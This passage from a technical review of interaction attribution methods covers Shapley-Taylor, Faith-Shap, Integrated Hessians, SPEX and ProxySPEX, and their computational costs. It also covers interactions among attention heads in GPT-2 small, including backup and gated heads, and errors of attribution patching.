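| Metagame on the Shapley value | $x_1$ | 0 | $I/2$ | $I/2$ |
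| Metagame on Integrated Gradients | $x_1$ | 0 | $I/3$ | $2I/3$ |
| Metagame on gradient × input | $x_1$ | 0 | $I$ | $2I$ |

The last row multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. Its entries sum to $x_1+3I$, while the output is $x_1+I$. The metagame separates single effects from interactions here, but its scores don't sum to the output because the first-order method's scores don't.

The two directions of a pair sum to scores from older methods. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the metagame on the Shapley value yields the Shapley-Taylor index at order 2, and that the metagame on Integrated Gradients yields Sum of Powers. The first proof uses Möbius coefficients. The Shapley value gives feature $i$ a share $a(S)/|S|$ of every interaction $S$ that contains it. In the metagame, the other $|S|-1$ members divide that share equally, so

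$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\ni i,j}\frac{a(S)}{|S|(|S|-1)}$$

The effect in the opposite direction is equal, and the two add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor score. In model B, feature 2's Shapley value of 3.5 splits into 2 from itself, 0.5 from feature 1 and 1 from feature 3. The effect of feature 2 on feature 3 is also 1, so the Shapley-Taylor score for features 2 and 3 is 2.

Baniecki and colleagues show that in three older indices (n-Shapley values, Faith-Shap and the Shapley-Taylor index), a feature's order-2 main effect plus half the sum of its pair scores equals its Shapley value. For feature 2 in model B, the Shapley-Taylor index gives $2+\tfrac12(1+2)$ and Faith-Shap gives $1.5+\tfrac12(1.5+2.5)$, both 3.5. The indices differ only in how much of each feature's Shapley value they assign to its main effect rather than to its interactions.

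A directed score describes how an attribution method divides credit, and it isn't evidence that one feature controls another inside the model. On the Shapley value, the scores in the two directions are always equal, so they add nothing to the Shapley-Taylor index. On Integrated Gradients, feature 1 in the example has twice as much influence on feature 2 as feature 2 has on feature 1, because the method assigns credit by exponent and feature 2 has the larger one. But masking either feature removes the whole interaction.

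In the same example, the bivariate Shapley value, an earlier directed score from 2022, counts half of $x_1$ as an effect of feature 1 on feature 2, even when the interaction is zero.

Baniecki and colleagues also found leakage in a transformer with 760 parameters, which they trained to add and subtract two integers between $-9$ and 9. For a problem that subtracted $-5$, Integrated Hessians gave the minus sign an effect of its own, although a minus sign should have no effect until the number after it is known. The metagame scores reflected this dependence.

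The paper's largest quantitative test used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. Each example paired a grid of four labelled photographs with a text that named one to four of the objects in them. A method's score is the share of its interactions that link each word to the right photograph, and random interactions would score 0.25. Grad-ECLIP is a first-order method that uses gradients to score patches of the image. Its metagame version treats the words as players and measures how each word changes the patches' scores.

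| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Metagame on Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| FIxLIP, an interaction method | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| exCLIP, an interaction method | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The rise from 0.25 to 0.84 is less impressive than it looks, because a first-order map gives each patch the same score for every word and so can't beat chance when four objects are named. FIxLIP and exCLIP are more useful comparisons, since they also score pairs. The metagame did better than one and slightly worse than the other, and took much less time than either. It reached 0.90 when applied to a different first-order method, based on attention. The test assumes that CLIP links each word to the object it names, so a faithful explanation would score badly in a case where CLIP didn't.

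### Why axioms pick no winner

The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap both satisfy linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and completeness. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compares their uniqueness results. The Shapley-Taylor index is the only index that satisfies these four axioms and interaction distribution, while Faith-Shap is the only one that satisfies them and faithfulness. No index can satisfy the four axioms and both additional requirements, because the two indices give different values even for a product of three features.

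| Method | What makes it unique | Share of $x_1x_2x_3$ per pair | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | interaction distribution | 1/3 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | best fit to masked outputs | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Shapley interaction index | recursive axiom, without completeness | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Integrated Hessians | its rule for products of powers | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Sum of Powers | its rule for products of powers | 1/3 | 0 |

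Each row follows from a consistent set of requirements. A uniqueness proof shows that only one method meets a set of requirements, but gives no reason to prefer those requirements. Here, the deciding requirement is always a rule for assigning an interaction that has no score of its own. The model's outputs determine the three-way interaction but not how to divide it among pairs and single features, so they can't settle which rule to use. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and recommend choosing a method to suit the purpose.

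Gevaert and Saeys show that three choices define any attribution method based on removing features: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to combine the resulting outputs into scores. Game-theoretic axioms restrict only the last of these. Two analysts who both use the Shapley-Taylor index can get contradictory scores if one replaces words with blanks and the other replaces them with plausible substitutes.

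Measuring the quality of explanations doesn't automatically show which method is best. Gevaert and Saeys point to studies in which different quality measures favoured different methods. Some measures also use the same criterion that defines a method. If a test measures how well the scores predict the outputs for masked inputs, and draws those inputs with Faith-Shap's weights, no other complete index of the same order can beat Faith-Shap.

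## 2020 to 2026: what the methods cost, and how interaction scores reached inputs of a thousand features

The exact Shapley-Taylor index requires the model's output for every masked version of an input, which is about a million versions for a 20-word sentence. Prompts for language models often have hundreds or thousands of words, so researchers either estimate interaction scores from a sample of masked inputs or use methods that need far fewer of them.

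### Model calls for 20, 100 and 1,000 features

The table lists the number of model calls, except for Integrated Hessians, where it lists the number of Hessian-vector products. A Hessian-vector product multiplies the matrix of second derivatives by a chosen vector without building the matrix, and takes a few times as long as an ordinary model call. SPEX and ProxySPEX are algorithms from 2025.

| Method | 20 features | 100 features | 1,000 features |
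|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, exact | 1,048,576 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | $1.1\times10^{301}$ |
| Shapley-Taylor pairs, one random ordering | 211 | 5,051 | 500,501 |
| ArchDetect | 422 | 10,102 | 1,001,002 |
| Integrated Hessians, 50 points | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Integrated Hessians, 300 points | 6,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| SPEX, largest published setting | 21,504 | 31,488 | 43,008 |
| ProxySPEX, published range of budgets | 173 to 692 | 1,329 to 5,315 | 19,932 to 79,726 |

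These figures are budgets, and methods with the same budget can differ in accuracy. The ProxySPEX figures for all three input lengths come from a published formula, although the developers tested ProxySPEX only on inputs of about 60 to 512 features.

ArchDetect tests each pair of features in two contexts, one with all other features masked and one with them present. The first context requires the model's output for the fully masked input, for each feature alone and for each pair alone. The second requires the output for the full input, for the input with each single feature masked and for the input with each pair masked. Different pairs share most of these outputs, so $p$ features require $p^2+p+2$ calls in total. Tsang and colleagues describe the growth as quadratic, which is manageable for a sentence but slow for a long prompt. At a tenth of a second per call, 1,000 features would take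 about 28 hours if the calls ran one at a time.

ArchAttribute needs one call per group plus one for the baseline. ArchDetect has already made most of these calls, so only groups of three or more features require a new one. If ArchDetect keeps three pairs for a sentence, at most one group can be that large.

Integrated Hessians can score pairs of words without building the full Hessian. At each of its roughly 50 to 300 points, one can multiply the Hessian by one word's difference from the baseline, multiply the result by another word's difference, and add up. One Hessian-vector product per word at each point therefore gives that word's scores with all the others. Building the full Hessian would take one product per input number at each point, and a language model represents each word by hundreds of numbers. The table assumes the shorter method.

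Janizek and colleagues timed Integrated Hessians against alternatives on a network with five layers of 128 units. They computed every pair's score for 1,000 inputs, with 5, 50 and 500 features per input. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives when there were few features, but its running time grew more slowly as the number of features increased. A sampled estimate of the Shapley interaction index, with only 200 samples, would have taken about 1,000 hours at 500 features, so they didn't finish it.

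That comparison depends partly on the estimator. If it tests each of the 124,750 pairs separately, with 200 samples and four calls per sample, one input takes about 100 million calls. Later estimators use the same outputs for many pairs, so the 1,000-hour figure doesn't apply to sampling today.

### Hessians for large networks

Two later methods make second derivatives easier to obtain. *SmoothHess* (2023) estimates the Hessian of a ReLU network from ordinary gradients, without replacing ReLU by Softplus. It adds random noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to the input and averages the gradient multiplied by the noise:

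$$H\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^\top\big]$$

This is the Hessian of a smoothed network, whose output at $x$ is the original network's average output around $x$. For example, at the bend of a single ReLU, the gradient is 1 when the noise is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the formula gives $0.40/\sigma$. Averaging the ReLU's own second derivatives would give zero, however many samples were used.

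The method still has to store and update a score for every pair of inputs. For ImageNet, a standard image collection, *SmoothHess* puts the number of scores at about $10^{10}$ per photograph, which takes about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. The scores also describe the neighbourhood of the input instead of the path from a baseline, so they don't sum to the change in output.

Hessian-vector products avoid the storage problem. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use them to explain language models of up to 70 billion parameters. HETA scores how much each earlier token, a word or piece of a word, contributed to the next one. The score combines how much attention flows from the token to the prediction, how much masking the token changes the prediction, and a measure of curvature:

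$$S_i\approx\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\big\lVert\Pi_iH\,\Pi_ir_k\big\rVert_1$$

Here $r_k$ is a vector of random signs and $\Pi_i$ keeps only the numbers that represent token $i$. To save time, Pramanik and colleagues approximate the Hessian with a rank-64 matrix inside overlapping windows of 512 tokens. For the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, they compute second derivatives only in the last six layers. They still list running time, memory use and long texts as limitations.

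HETA doesn't score pairs, and its curvature term captures less about interactions than its description suggests. Because $\Pi_i$ appears on both sides of $H$, the term uses only second derivatives within a single token. For $x_1x_2$, where each token is one number, those derivatives are zero, so the curvature term is zero for both tokens even though they interact. The product $H\,\Pi_ir_k$ also contains the derivatives that link token $i$ to every other token, but the left-hand $\Pi_i$ removes them. Someone who wanted pair scores could keep them with almost no extra computation.

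Pramanik and colleagues report that their shortcuts barely affect quality, but one of their main measures is hard to interpret. This measure subtracts the share of attribution on irrelevant text from the share on relevant text. A difference between two shares can't exceed 1, but the published values go up to 5.10.

Neither approach is feasible for larger sets. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that the computation needed for higher derivatives grows exponentially with the size of the set, so their method finds pairs first and builds sets from them.

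### Estimating Shapley scores from a sample

The simplest way to estimate the Shapley-Taylor index is to average the scores from random orderings of the features. For features 2 and 3 in model B, $x_1+2x_2+4x_3+x_2x_3+3x_1x_2x_3$, the scores from single orderings average 2, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. With 100 orderings the typical error is 0.14, and reducing it to 0.014 takes 10,000 orderings.

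Scoring all pairs of 20 features takes 211 calls per ordering. In the Archipelago test with 40 features, finding most of a rule's pairs takes about 440 orderings, or roughly 340,000 calls, compared with 1,642 for ArchDetect.

SHAP-IQ, which Fumagalli and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of each call. It rests on the fact that a pair's score is a weighted sum of all masked outputs. For the Shapley-Taylor index at order 2, expanding the discrete derivatives gives

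$$I_{ij}=\frac2n\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|T\cap\{i,j\}|}\binom{n-1}{|T\setminus\{i,j\}|}^{-1}F(T)$$

Every output $F(T)$ appears in the formula for every pair, though with a different weight. One model call can therefore update the scores of all 190 pairs among 20 features. SVARM-IQ, a 2024 follow-up, groups the masked inputs by how many features are present and which of them belong to the pair. The weight is the same within each group, so the estimator can average the outputs group by group, which removes the sampling error caused by differences between groups.

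The open-source library shapiq contains both estimators. Baniecki and colleagues use it for their metagame. As a rule of thumb, they compute Shapley values exactly when there are fewer than 20 features. For larger inputs, they recommend random sampling if the analyst wants scores for many targets, and regression-based estimators if there are many features but only a few targets matter.

Kang and colleagues tested how well such estimates describe DistilBERT's ratings of film reviews. They added up the scores of all the sets present in each masked review and used $R^2$ to measure how well the totals matched the model's outputs. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no better than always guessing the average output, and a negative value means worse than that guess. For the Shapley-Taylor index at order 2, estimated with SVARM-IQ, $R^2$ was 0.72 for reviews of 8 to 15 words, 0.46 for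 16 to 31 words and $-0.30$ for 32 to 63 words. At order 3 it was 0.81 for the shortest reviews and $-710.85$ for those of 16 to 31 words.

Part of this decline comes from the index itself, which relies on almost empty inputs while the test masks about half the words. But an $R^2$ of $-710.85$ is more likely due to sampling error. A review of 31 words has 4,495 triples, and a prediction for a half-masked version adds up the scores of hundreds of them, along with the errors in those scores. On two question-answering datasets, the Shapley-Taylor estimates didn't finish within thirty minutes.

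### SPEX: a few large interactions and a code to find them

All the methods so far list every pair or every set up to a chosen size. For 1,000 features, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. SPEX avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few sets matter and choosing masked inputs that make it possible to identify those sets from the model's outputs.

It uses the Fourier transform for functions of masks, which writes the model's output as

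$$F(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,\hat F(T)$$

Each coefficient $\hat F(T)$ belongs to a set $T$ of features. The output is the sum of these coefficients, each with a plus sign when an even number of the features in $T$ are present and a minus sign when an odd number are. The product $x_1x_2$ has coefficients $\tfrac14$ for the empty set, $-\tfrac14$ for each single feature and $\tfrac14$ for the pair. With both features present, the signed coefficients add up to $\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac14=1$, and with any other mask they add up to 0.

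The coefficients are convertible into every score in the earlier sections. For example, a set's Möbius coefficient is

$$a(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}\hat F(T)$$

In model B, $\hat F(\{2,3\})=\tfrac58$ and $\hat F(\{1,2,3\})=-\tfrac38$, so $a(\{2,3\})=4\left(\tfrac58-\tfrac38\right)=1$, as before. Earlier work searched for Möbius coefficients directly, but small errors in the outputs grow in that calculation. Kang and colleagues search for Fourier coefficients instead, where these errors stay small.

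With its largest published setting, SPEX works as follows:

1. It links each of eight switches to a random half of the features. Whether a feature is present depends on whether an even or odd number of its switches are on. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 masked inputs.
2. It runs the model on these inputs and applies a Fourier transform to the outputs. The result is 256 totals, and each total is the sum of the coefficients of many different sets.
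3. It repeats the runs with a selection of features reversed, so that those present become masked and those masked become present. A set's coefficient changes sign if the selection contains an odd number of its members.
4. For each total, it reads the pattern of sign changes across many selections and works out which set could have produced it.
5. It does all this with three independent sets of switches. Once it has identified a set in one of them, it subtracts that set's coefficient from the totals in the others, which can reveal further sets. It continues until it finds nothing new.

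The second step assumes that there are few interactions. If 100 sets have large coefficients, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its total. The chance that a set shares its total with another large one in all three arrangements is about 3%, and the subtraction in the last step can still recover some of these sets.

The third and fourth steps resemble sending a message over a noisy line. Suppose only the set $\{2,5\}$ contributes to a total of 0.3. Reversing feature 2 changes the total to $-0.3$, while reversing feature 7, or features 2 and 5 together, leaves it unchanged. Reversing one feature at a time would identify any set, but 1,000 features would need 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead chooses which features to reverse together with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. Because the code assumes sets of at most five features, 55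 selections are enough. Including the original runs, this takes $3\times256\times56=43{,}008$ calls.

Real totals also contain many small coefficients, which can flip some of the signs. The basic decoder still finds the right set if the set's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can therefore identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but a set of five only if every sign is right. SPEX improves on this by also factoring in how clear each sign is. It fixes all the masked inputs in advance, so the calls can run in parallel.

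SPEX is wasteful for very short inputs. An input with 14 features has 16,384 masked versions, fewer than the 21,504 calls in the budget, so an analyst could run the model on every version and compute the interaction scores exactly.

### How well SPEX reconstructed model outputs

Kang and colleagues used 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, and 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, with a compressed version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. HotpotQA answers depend on several Wikipedia articles, and the features were sentences. DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and the features were words. They measured $R^2$ on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each input. The table gives the results for film reviews. The first-order scores are Banzhaf values, which matched or beat the other first-order methods at every length.

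| Words in review | SPEX | First-order scores | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | Faith-Shap, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | too slow | too slow |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | too slow | too slow |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow | too slow |

The gain of up to 20% given in the published summary matches the result for the longest reviews, where 0.71 is 20% higher than 0.59. The gain was larger at some other lengths. On DROP, the gain in $R^2$ ranged from 0.04 to 0.29, but SPEX reached only 0.48 to 0.67, which left a third to a half of the variation in the output unexplained.

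Below about 60 features, SPEX has no clear advantage. Faith-Banzhaf with triples scored 0.98 on reviews of 16 to 31 words, slightly better than SPEX. On HotpotQA inputs with 16 to 31 sentences, it scored 0.72 and SPEX scored 0.67. Kang and colleagues themselves suggest listing all the small sets of features and fitting a regression when the input is short enough.

One application of SPEX was a modified trolley problem that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, usually got wrong. The runaway trolley was heading away from the five people instead of towards them, so there was no reason to pull the lever, yet the model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which fits the idea that the model had recognised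 the famous version of the puzzle.

A smaller Llama model also failed, but SPEX pointed to a different part of the text. Many words in the last sentence, about not having stretched, had negative individual effects. This was odd because the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. When the researchers deleted it, the model's accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%. This supports SPEX's finding that the sentence hurt, but it doesn't test any particular interaction. They didn't run a similar check on GPT-4o mini.

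### ProxySPEX: interactions read from decision trees

Tens of thousands of calls per explanation are too many for a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number with a second assumption, that when a group of features interacts, some smaller groups within it do too. If "never", "fails" and "impress" matter as a triple, some of the pairs among them should also matter, so an algorithm can build up to the triple from its parts.

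Gradient-boosted trees do this by design. They are sums of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. A tree splits first on a feature that helps alone, then looks for a second feature that helps given the first. ProxySPEX trains such a model to imitate the language model:

1. It masks features at random, each with probability one half, and records the language model's outputs. For $n$ features it uses $\alpha\,n\log_2n$ masked inputs, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8 in the published tests.
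2. It fits boosted trees that predict the output from the mask, and picks their number and depth by cross-validation.
3. It calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest, typically about 200.
4. It re-estimates those coefficients by regression on the recorded outputs, if that lowers the prediction error.

The third step needs no further model calls. A leaf of a tree has a constant output, so its only coefficient belongs to the empty set. At a split on feature $i$, let $L(S)$ and $R(S)$ be the coefficients of the branches for "masked" and "present". The combined coefficients are

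$$\hat F(S)=\frac{L(S)+R(S)}2,\qquad \hat F(S\cup\{i\})=\frac{L(S)-R(S)}2$$

A tree that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both present, and 0 otherwise, can split on feature 1 and then on feature 2. The inner split on feature 2 has coefficients $\tfrac12$ for the empty set and $-\tfrac12$ for feature 2. Combining this branch with the constant 0 at the split on feature 1 gives $\tfrac14$ for the empty set, $-\tfrac14$ for each single feature and $\tfrac14$ for the pair, the same coefficients as for the product above. The formula in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* instead computes interaction scores directly from such trees.

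Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, 50 HotpotQA examples with 64 to 128 sentences, 50 DROP examples with 256 to 512 words, and 50 captioned photographs with 60 to 85 features. Each photograph's features were 48 image patches and the words of its caption, and the model was CLIP. For HotpotQA and DROP, they name Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text but the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX experiments in the appendix.

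For comparison, they fitted a first-order model with the lasso, which shrinks unimportant terms to zero. ProxySPEX reconstructed the outputs about 15 to 25% better on average. The lasso stopped improving as the number of masked inputs grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving, as one would expect if the remaining variation comes from interactions. With the same small budgets, SPEX often did worse than the lasso.

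On the reviews and photographs, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX to reach the same $R^2$. It took about a third as long with DistilBERT and a fifth as long with CLIP. Running time fell less than the number of calls because fitting the trees also takes time, which matters less for a slower model.

The factor of ten won't hold at every input length. ProxySPEX's budget grows with $n\log_2n$, while SPEX's grows only with $\log n$ if the number of switches stays at eight. At 1,000 features, the largest ProxySPEX budget would be 79,726 calls, almost twice as many as SPEX uses. Which budget is adequate depends on whether the number of important interactions grows with input length. Butler and colleagues' formula assumes that it grows in proportion to length.

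The same algorithm works on anything that can be removed. Butler and colleagues applied it to attention heads and to training data. In the training-data experiment, the features were an image classifier's 50,000 training images, and each "model call" was a separately trained classifier. They used 300,000 classifiers (an $\alpha$ of only 0.38) that earlier researchers had trained on random halves of the data. ProxySPEX found near-duplicate images whose effects overlapped, and images that helped more together than separately.

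### When interactions are neither few nor nested

The evidence that only a few interactions matter is weaker for long inputs than it looks. SPEX found an average of 370 nonzero coefficients in reviews of 8 to 15 words and only 82 in reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, but its $R^2$ fell from 1.00 to 0.71 over the same range. SPEX may have missed many smaller interactions in the long reviews, so the low count doesn't show that those reviews had few interactions.

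To test the second assumption, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX, which doesn't assume that interactions are nested, until it reached an $R^2$ above 0.9 on 20 reviews and 20 captioned photographs. They then listed the sets of features with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each set. In more than 80% of cases, the smaller set was also on the list. A stricter count, which requires every subset to be on the list, gave lower rates that fell as the list grew longer.

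Some of this nesting comes from the Fourier transform. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ has a single Möbius coefficient, for the triple, because no feature or pair has any effect without the rest. Yet it has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset, so it counts as perfectly nested. A high rate can therefore occur even when features that act together have no effect alone. It does indicate that knowing whether one of them is present helps to predict the output on average, which is what a tree needs for its first split.

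With XOR, by contrast, the average output is one half whether or not feature 1 is present, so splitting on that feature doesn't improve the tree's fit. Butler and colleagues built artificial functions from ten interactions of this kind, each among five features, and the boosted trees did badly. SPEX is well suited to these functions because each interaction has exactly one Fourier coefficient. An analyst can recognise the trees' failure from a low $R^2$ on masked inputs held out from training.

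That check doesn't work for a rule that requires 20 particular features to be present, such as the rules in the Archipelago test. The rule has over a million Fourier coefficients, each less than a millionth of its effect, so SPEX can't find them. ProxySPEX's random masks would almost certainly never satisfy the rule, and $R^2$ would barely change if an explanation left it out. Yet ArchDetect finds the rule, which holds on the actual input.

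## Interactions between neurons, attention heads and learned features, up to 2026

Researchers score a network's internal parts instead of its inputs when they want to know how it computes its output. These parts can be neurons, attention heads (the units of a transformer that move information between words) or learned features, which a second network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. The interaction formulas stay the same, but masking a neuron is less straightforward than masking a word.

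### Masking a part of the network

An experimenter can set a neuron's activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on a contrasting prompt (activation patching). Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the prompt being explained and about 5 on most others. Setting it to zero removes all 6, including the 5 or so that is present on most prompts, while setting it to its average removes only the difference of about 1 that is specific to this prompt.

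The choice of contrasting prompt also affects how attention heads rank. A standard test uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The score is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured in logits, the raw numbers it converts into probabilities. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ran this test on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. When the contrasting prompt has no repeated name, an "induction head" that helps detect the repetition ranks second. When the contrasting prompt only swaps the names, one of them still occurs twice, and that head drops out of the top 26.

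Masking an early neuron changes the activations of later ones, whereas masking a word leaves the other input words unchanged. Experimenters usually let those later activations change, so the early neuron's score includes the effects of those changes.

Second derivatives carry over as well. For Integrated Hessians, the activations replace the inputs, and $h$ becomes the difference between a part's actual and masked activation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the discrete derivative between one part and everything that bypasses it is

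$$\delta_M^\top\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the part's output and in the bypass, and $\bar H$ is the Hessian averaged over the whole parallelogram between the four combinations. Integrated Hessians averages only along the diagonal of that parallelogram. For a product of two neurons that both go from 0 to 1, the parallelogram gives 1 and Integrated Hessians gives 1/2, with both orders of the pair added.

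### A backup pair and a gated pair

In the first example, either of two neurons is enough for the full output:

$$f=\min(1,\,a_1+a_2)$$

In the second, neuron $g$ is a gate for neuron $v$:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(v+2g-2)$$

When $g=1$ the output is $v$, and when $g=0$ it is zero for any $v$ up to 2. Every neuron has activation 1 on the prompt and 0 when masked.

| | Backup pair | Gated pair ($g$, $v$) |
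|---|---|---|
| Output with both, with either one, with neither | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Drop in output when one neuron is removed | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Rise in output when one neuron is restored alone | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient with both active | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Gradient with both masked | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Discrete derivative | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor at order 2: singles; pair | 1, 1; −1 | 0, 0; 1 |
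| Integrated Hessians, both orders added | −0.35 | 0.36 |
| ArchAttribute, the pair as one group | 1 | 1 |

The backup pair behaves like the OR function from earlier, so removing one neuron at a time misses it, but the negative discrete derivative reveals it. Restoring one neuron at a time misses the gated pair instead.

Gradients can fail in both examples, depending on where one computes them. With the gate closed, the gradient for $g$ is zero even when $v$ is active and opening the gate would raise the output by 1. With both neurons active, the gradient for $g$ is 2, but closing the gate would lower the output by only 1.

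Both formulas are piecewise linear, so the Integrated Hessians values are the limits for ever sharper smoothing.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect in two ways on 1,000 pairs of prompts, by removing the head from a run on the original prompt and by restoring it in a run on the contrasting prompt. The first effect minus the second is the discrete derivative between the head and the rest of the model.

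Head 9 in layer 9, written L9H9, is a "name mover" that copies the right name to the output. Restoring it raises the score by 2.58, more than any other head does. Removing it lowers the score by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest drop. Its interaction with the rest of the model is therefore $-2.28$. When a model compensates for a missing part in this way, the effect is called self-repair. Researchers first mapped this circuit in 2023 and found its backup heads only by removing whole groups of heads together.

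A negative interaction with the rest of the model doesn't show which parts provide the backup. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed all the name movers, the effect of one backup head, L10H2, grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Another, L11H2, had lowered the score by 0.36 but now raised it by 0.24. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had almost no interaction with the name movers (at most 0.02 in size), even though they interacted negatively with the rest of the model.

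The heads that detect the repeated name behave like the gated pair. Restoring one of them alone does almost nothing, because the later heads that use its signal have nothing to work with. All 36 pairs that combine one of these heads with one of those later heads have a positive discrete derivative, between 0.004 and 0.503. (Vaidvanathan and colleagues print their pair scores with the opposite sign.)

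The sign of the discrete derivative can still be misleading. Two heads push the model towards the wrong name, and removing L8H6, one of the later heads, roughly halves their harmful effect, for example from $-1.25$ to $-0.62$. The derivative is negative, as it is for a backup pair, but these two heads depend on L8H6 instead of replacing it.

Interactions between large groups of attention heads can be larger than the groups' separate effects. Removing all 144 heads lowers the score by 3.68, while removing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowers it by about 4.8. The other 118 heads raise the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed.

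How much this matters depends on the task and the model. For subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word, removing heads and restoring them give almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.996. For the name task with no repeated name in the contrasting prompt, the correlation is 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Researchers also test their methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions in 99 of 129 such networks, so a method that ignores interactions could do well on them and still fail on a trained model.

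Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, took ten heads from the same GPT-2 circuit and tested all 1,024 combinations of masked and unmasked heads, replacing the masked ones with their mean activations. A head's effect varied widely depending on which other heads were unmasked. The effect of L9H9, for example, ranged from $-0.27$ to 0.53.

For each pair, synergy is the largest positive discrete derivative over all contexts, and redundancy is the largest negative one. The induction head and the later heads that use its signal had an average synergy of 0.38 and almost no redundancy, which agrees with the result from swapped activations. The induction head and a head that detects duplicate words had a redundancy of 0.23. These numbers are extremes over 256 contexts, so they don't measure how a pair typically interacts.

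In Aghilar and colleagues' results, pairs of name movers have an average synergy of 0.27 and an average redundancy of 0.17. These averages don't support their description of heads with the same role as mostly redundant.

### Errors of attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate model call for every part. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, by multiplying the gradient at one of the two runs by the change $\delta$ in each part's activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the error of this estimate:

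$$\text{true effect}-\nabla_aM\cdot\delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\text{a smaller remainder}$$

where $M$ is the output as a function of the part's activation $a$. Earlier work had traced errors to neurons that switch between regions of their activation function, to effects that cancel, and to the softmax inside attention. Zhang and Wang find that most of the curvature comes from the network after the patched part. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. The gated pair is a simple case, since the bend that misleads the gradient is in the unit that reads $g$ and $v$.

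The correction adds the quadratic term to the estimate and takes one Hessian-vector product. It reduced the median error from 5.1% to 1.3% for heads in GPT-2 small, and from 35% to 12% for neurons in Pythia-410M, measured before their activation function. The correction can also overshoot. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

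The quadratic term is a part's interaction with itself. Masking several parts together adds cross terms $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$, which Zhang and Wang leave out because measuring them would take on the order of $n^2$ Hessian-vector products for $n$ parts. That estimate looks too high. Treating each part's shift as a variable lets one product give a part's cross terms with all the others, so $n$ products cover every pair. For GPT-2 small, that would be 144 products per prompt.

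Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) show in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors also have a pattern that makes them easier to correct. In their GPT-2 example, four components account for 80% of the total error, and many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measure a small sample of parts exactly and shift the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. The method also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model.

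Even when the effect of each part is measured accurately, a set of parts may not behave as expected when masked or kept together, for example when one part backs up another.

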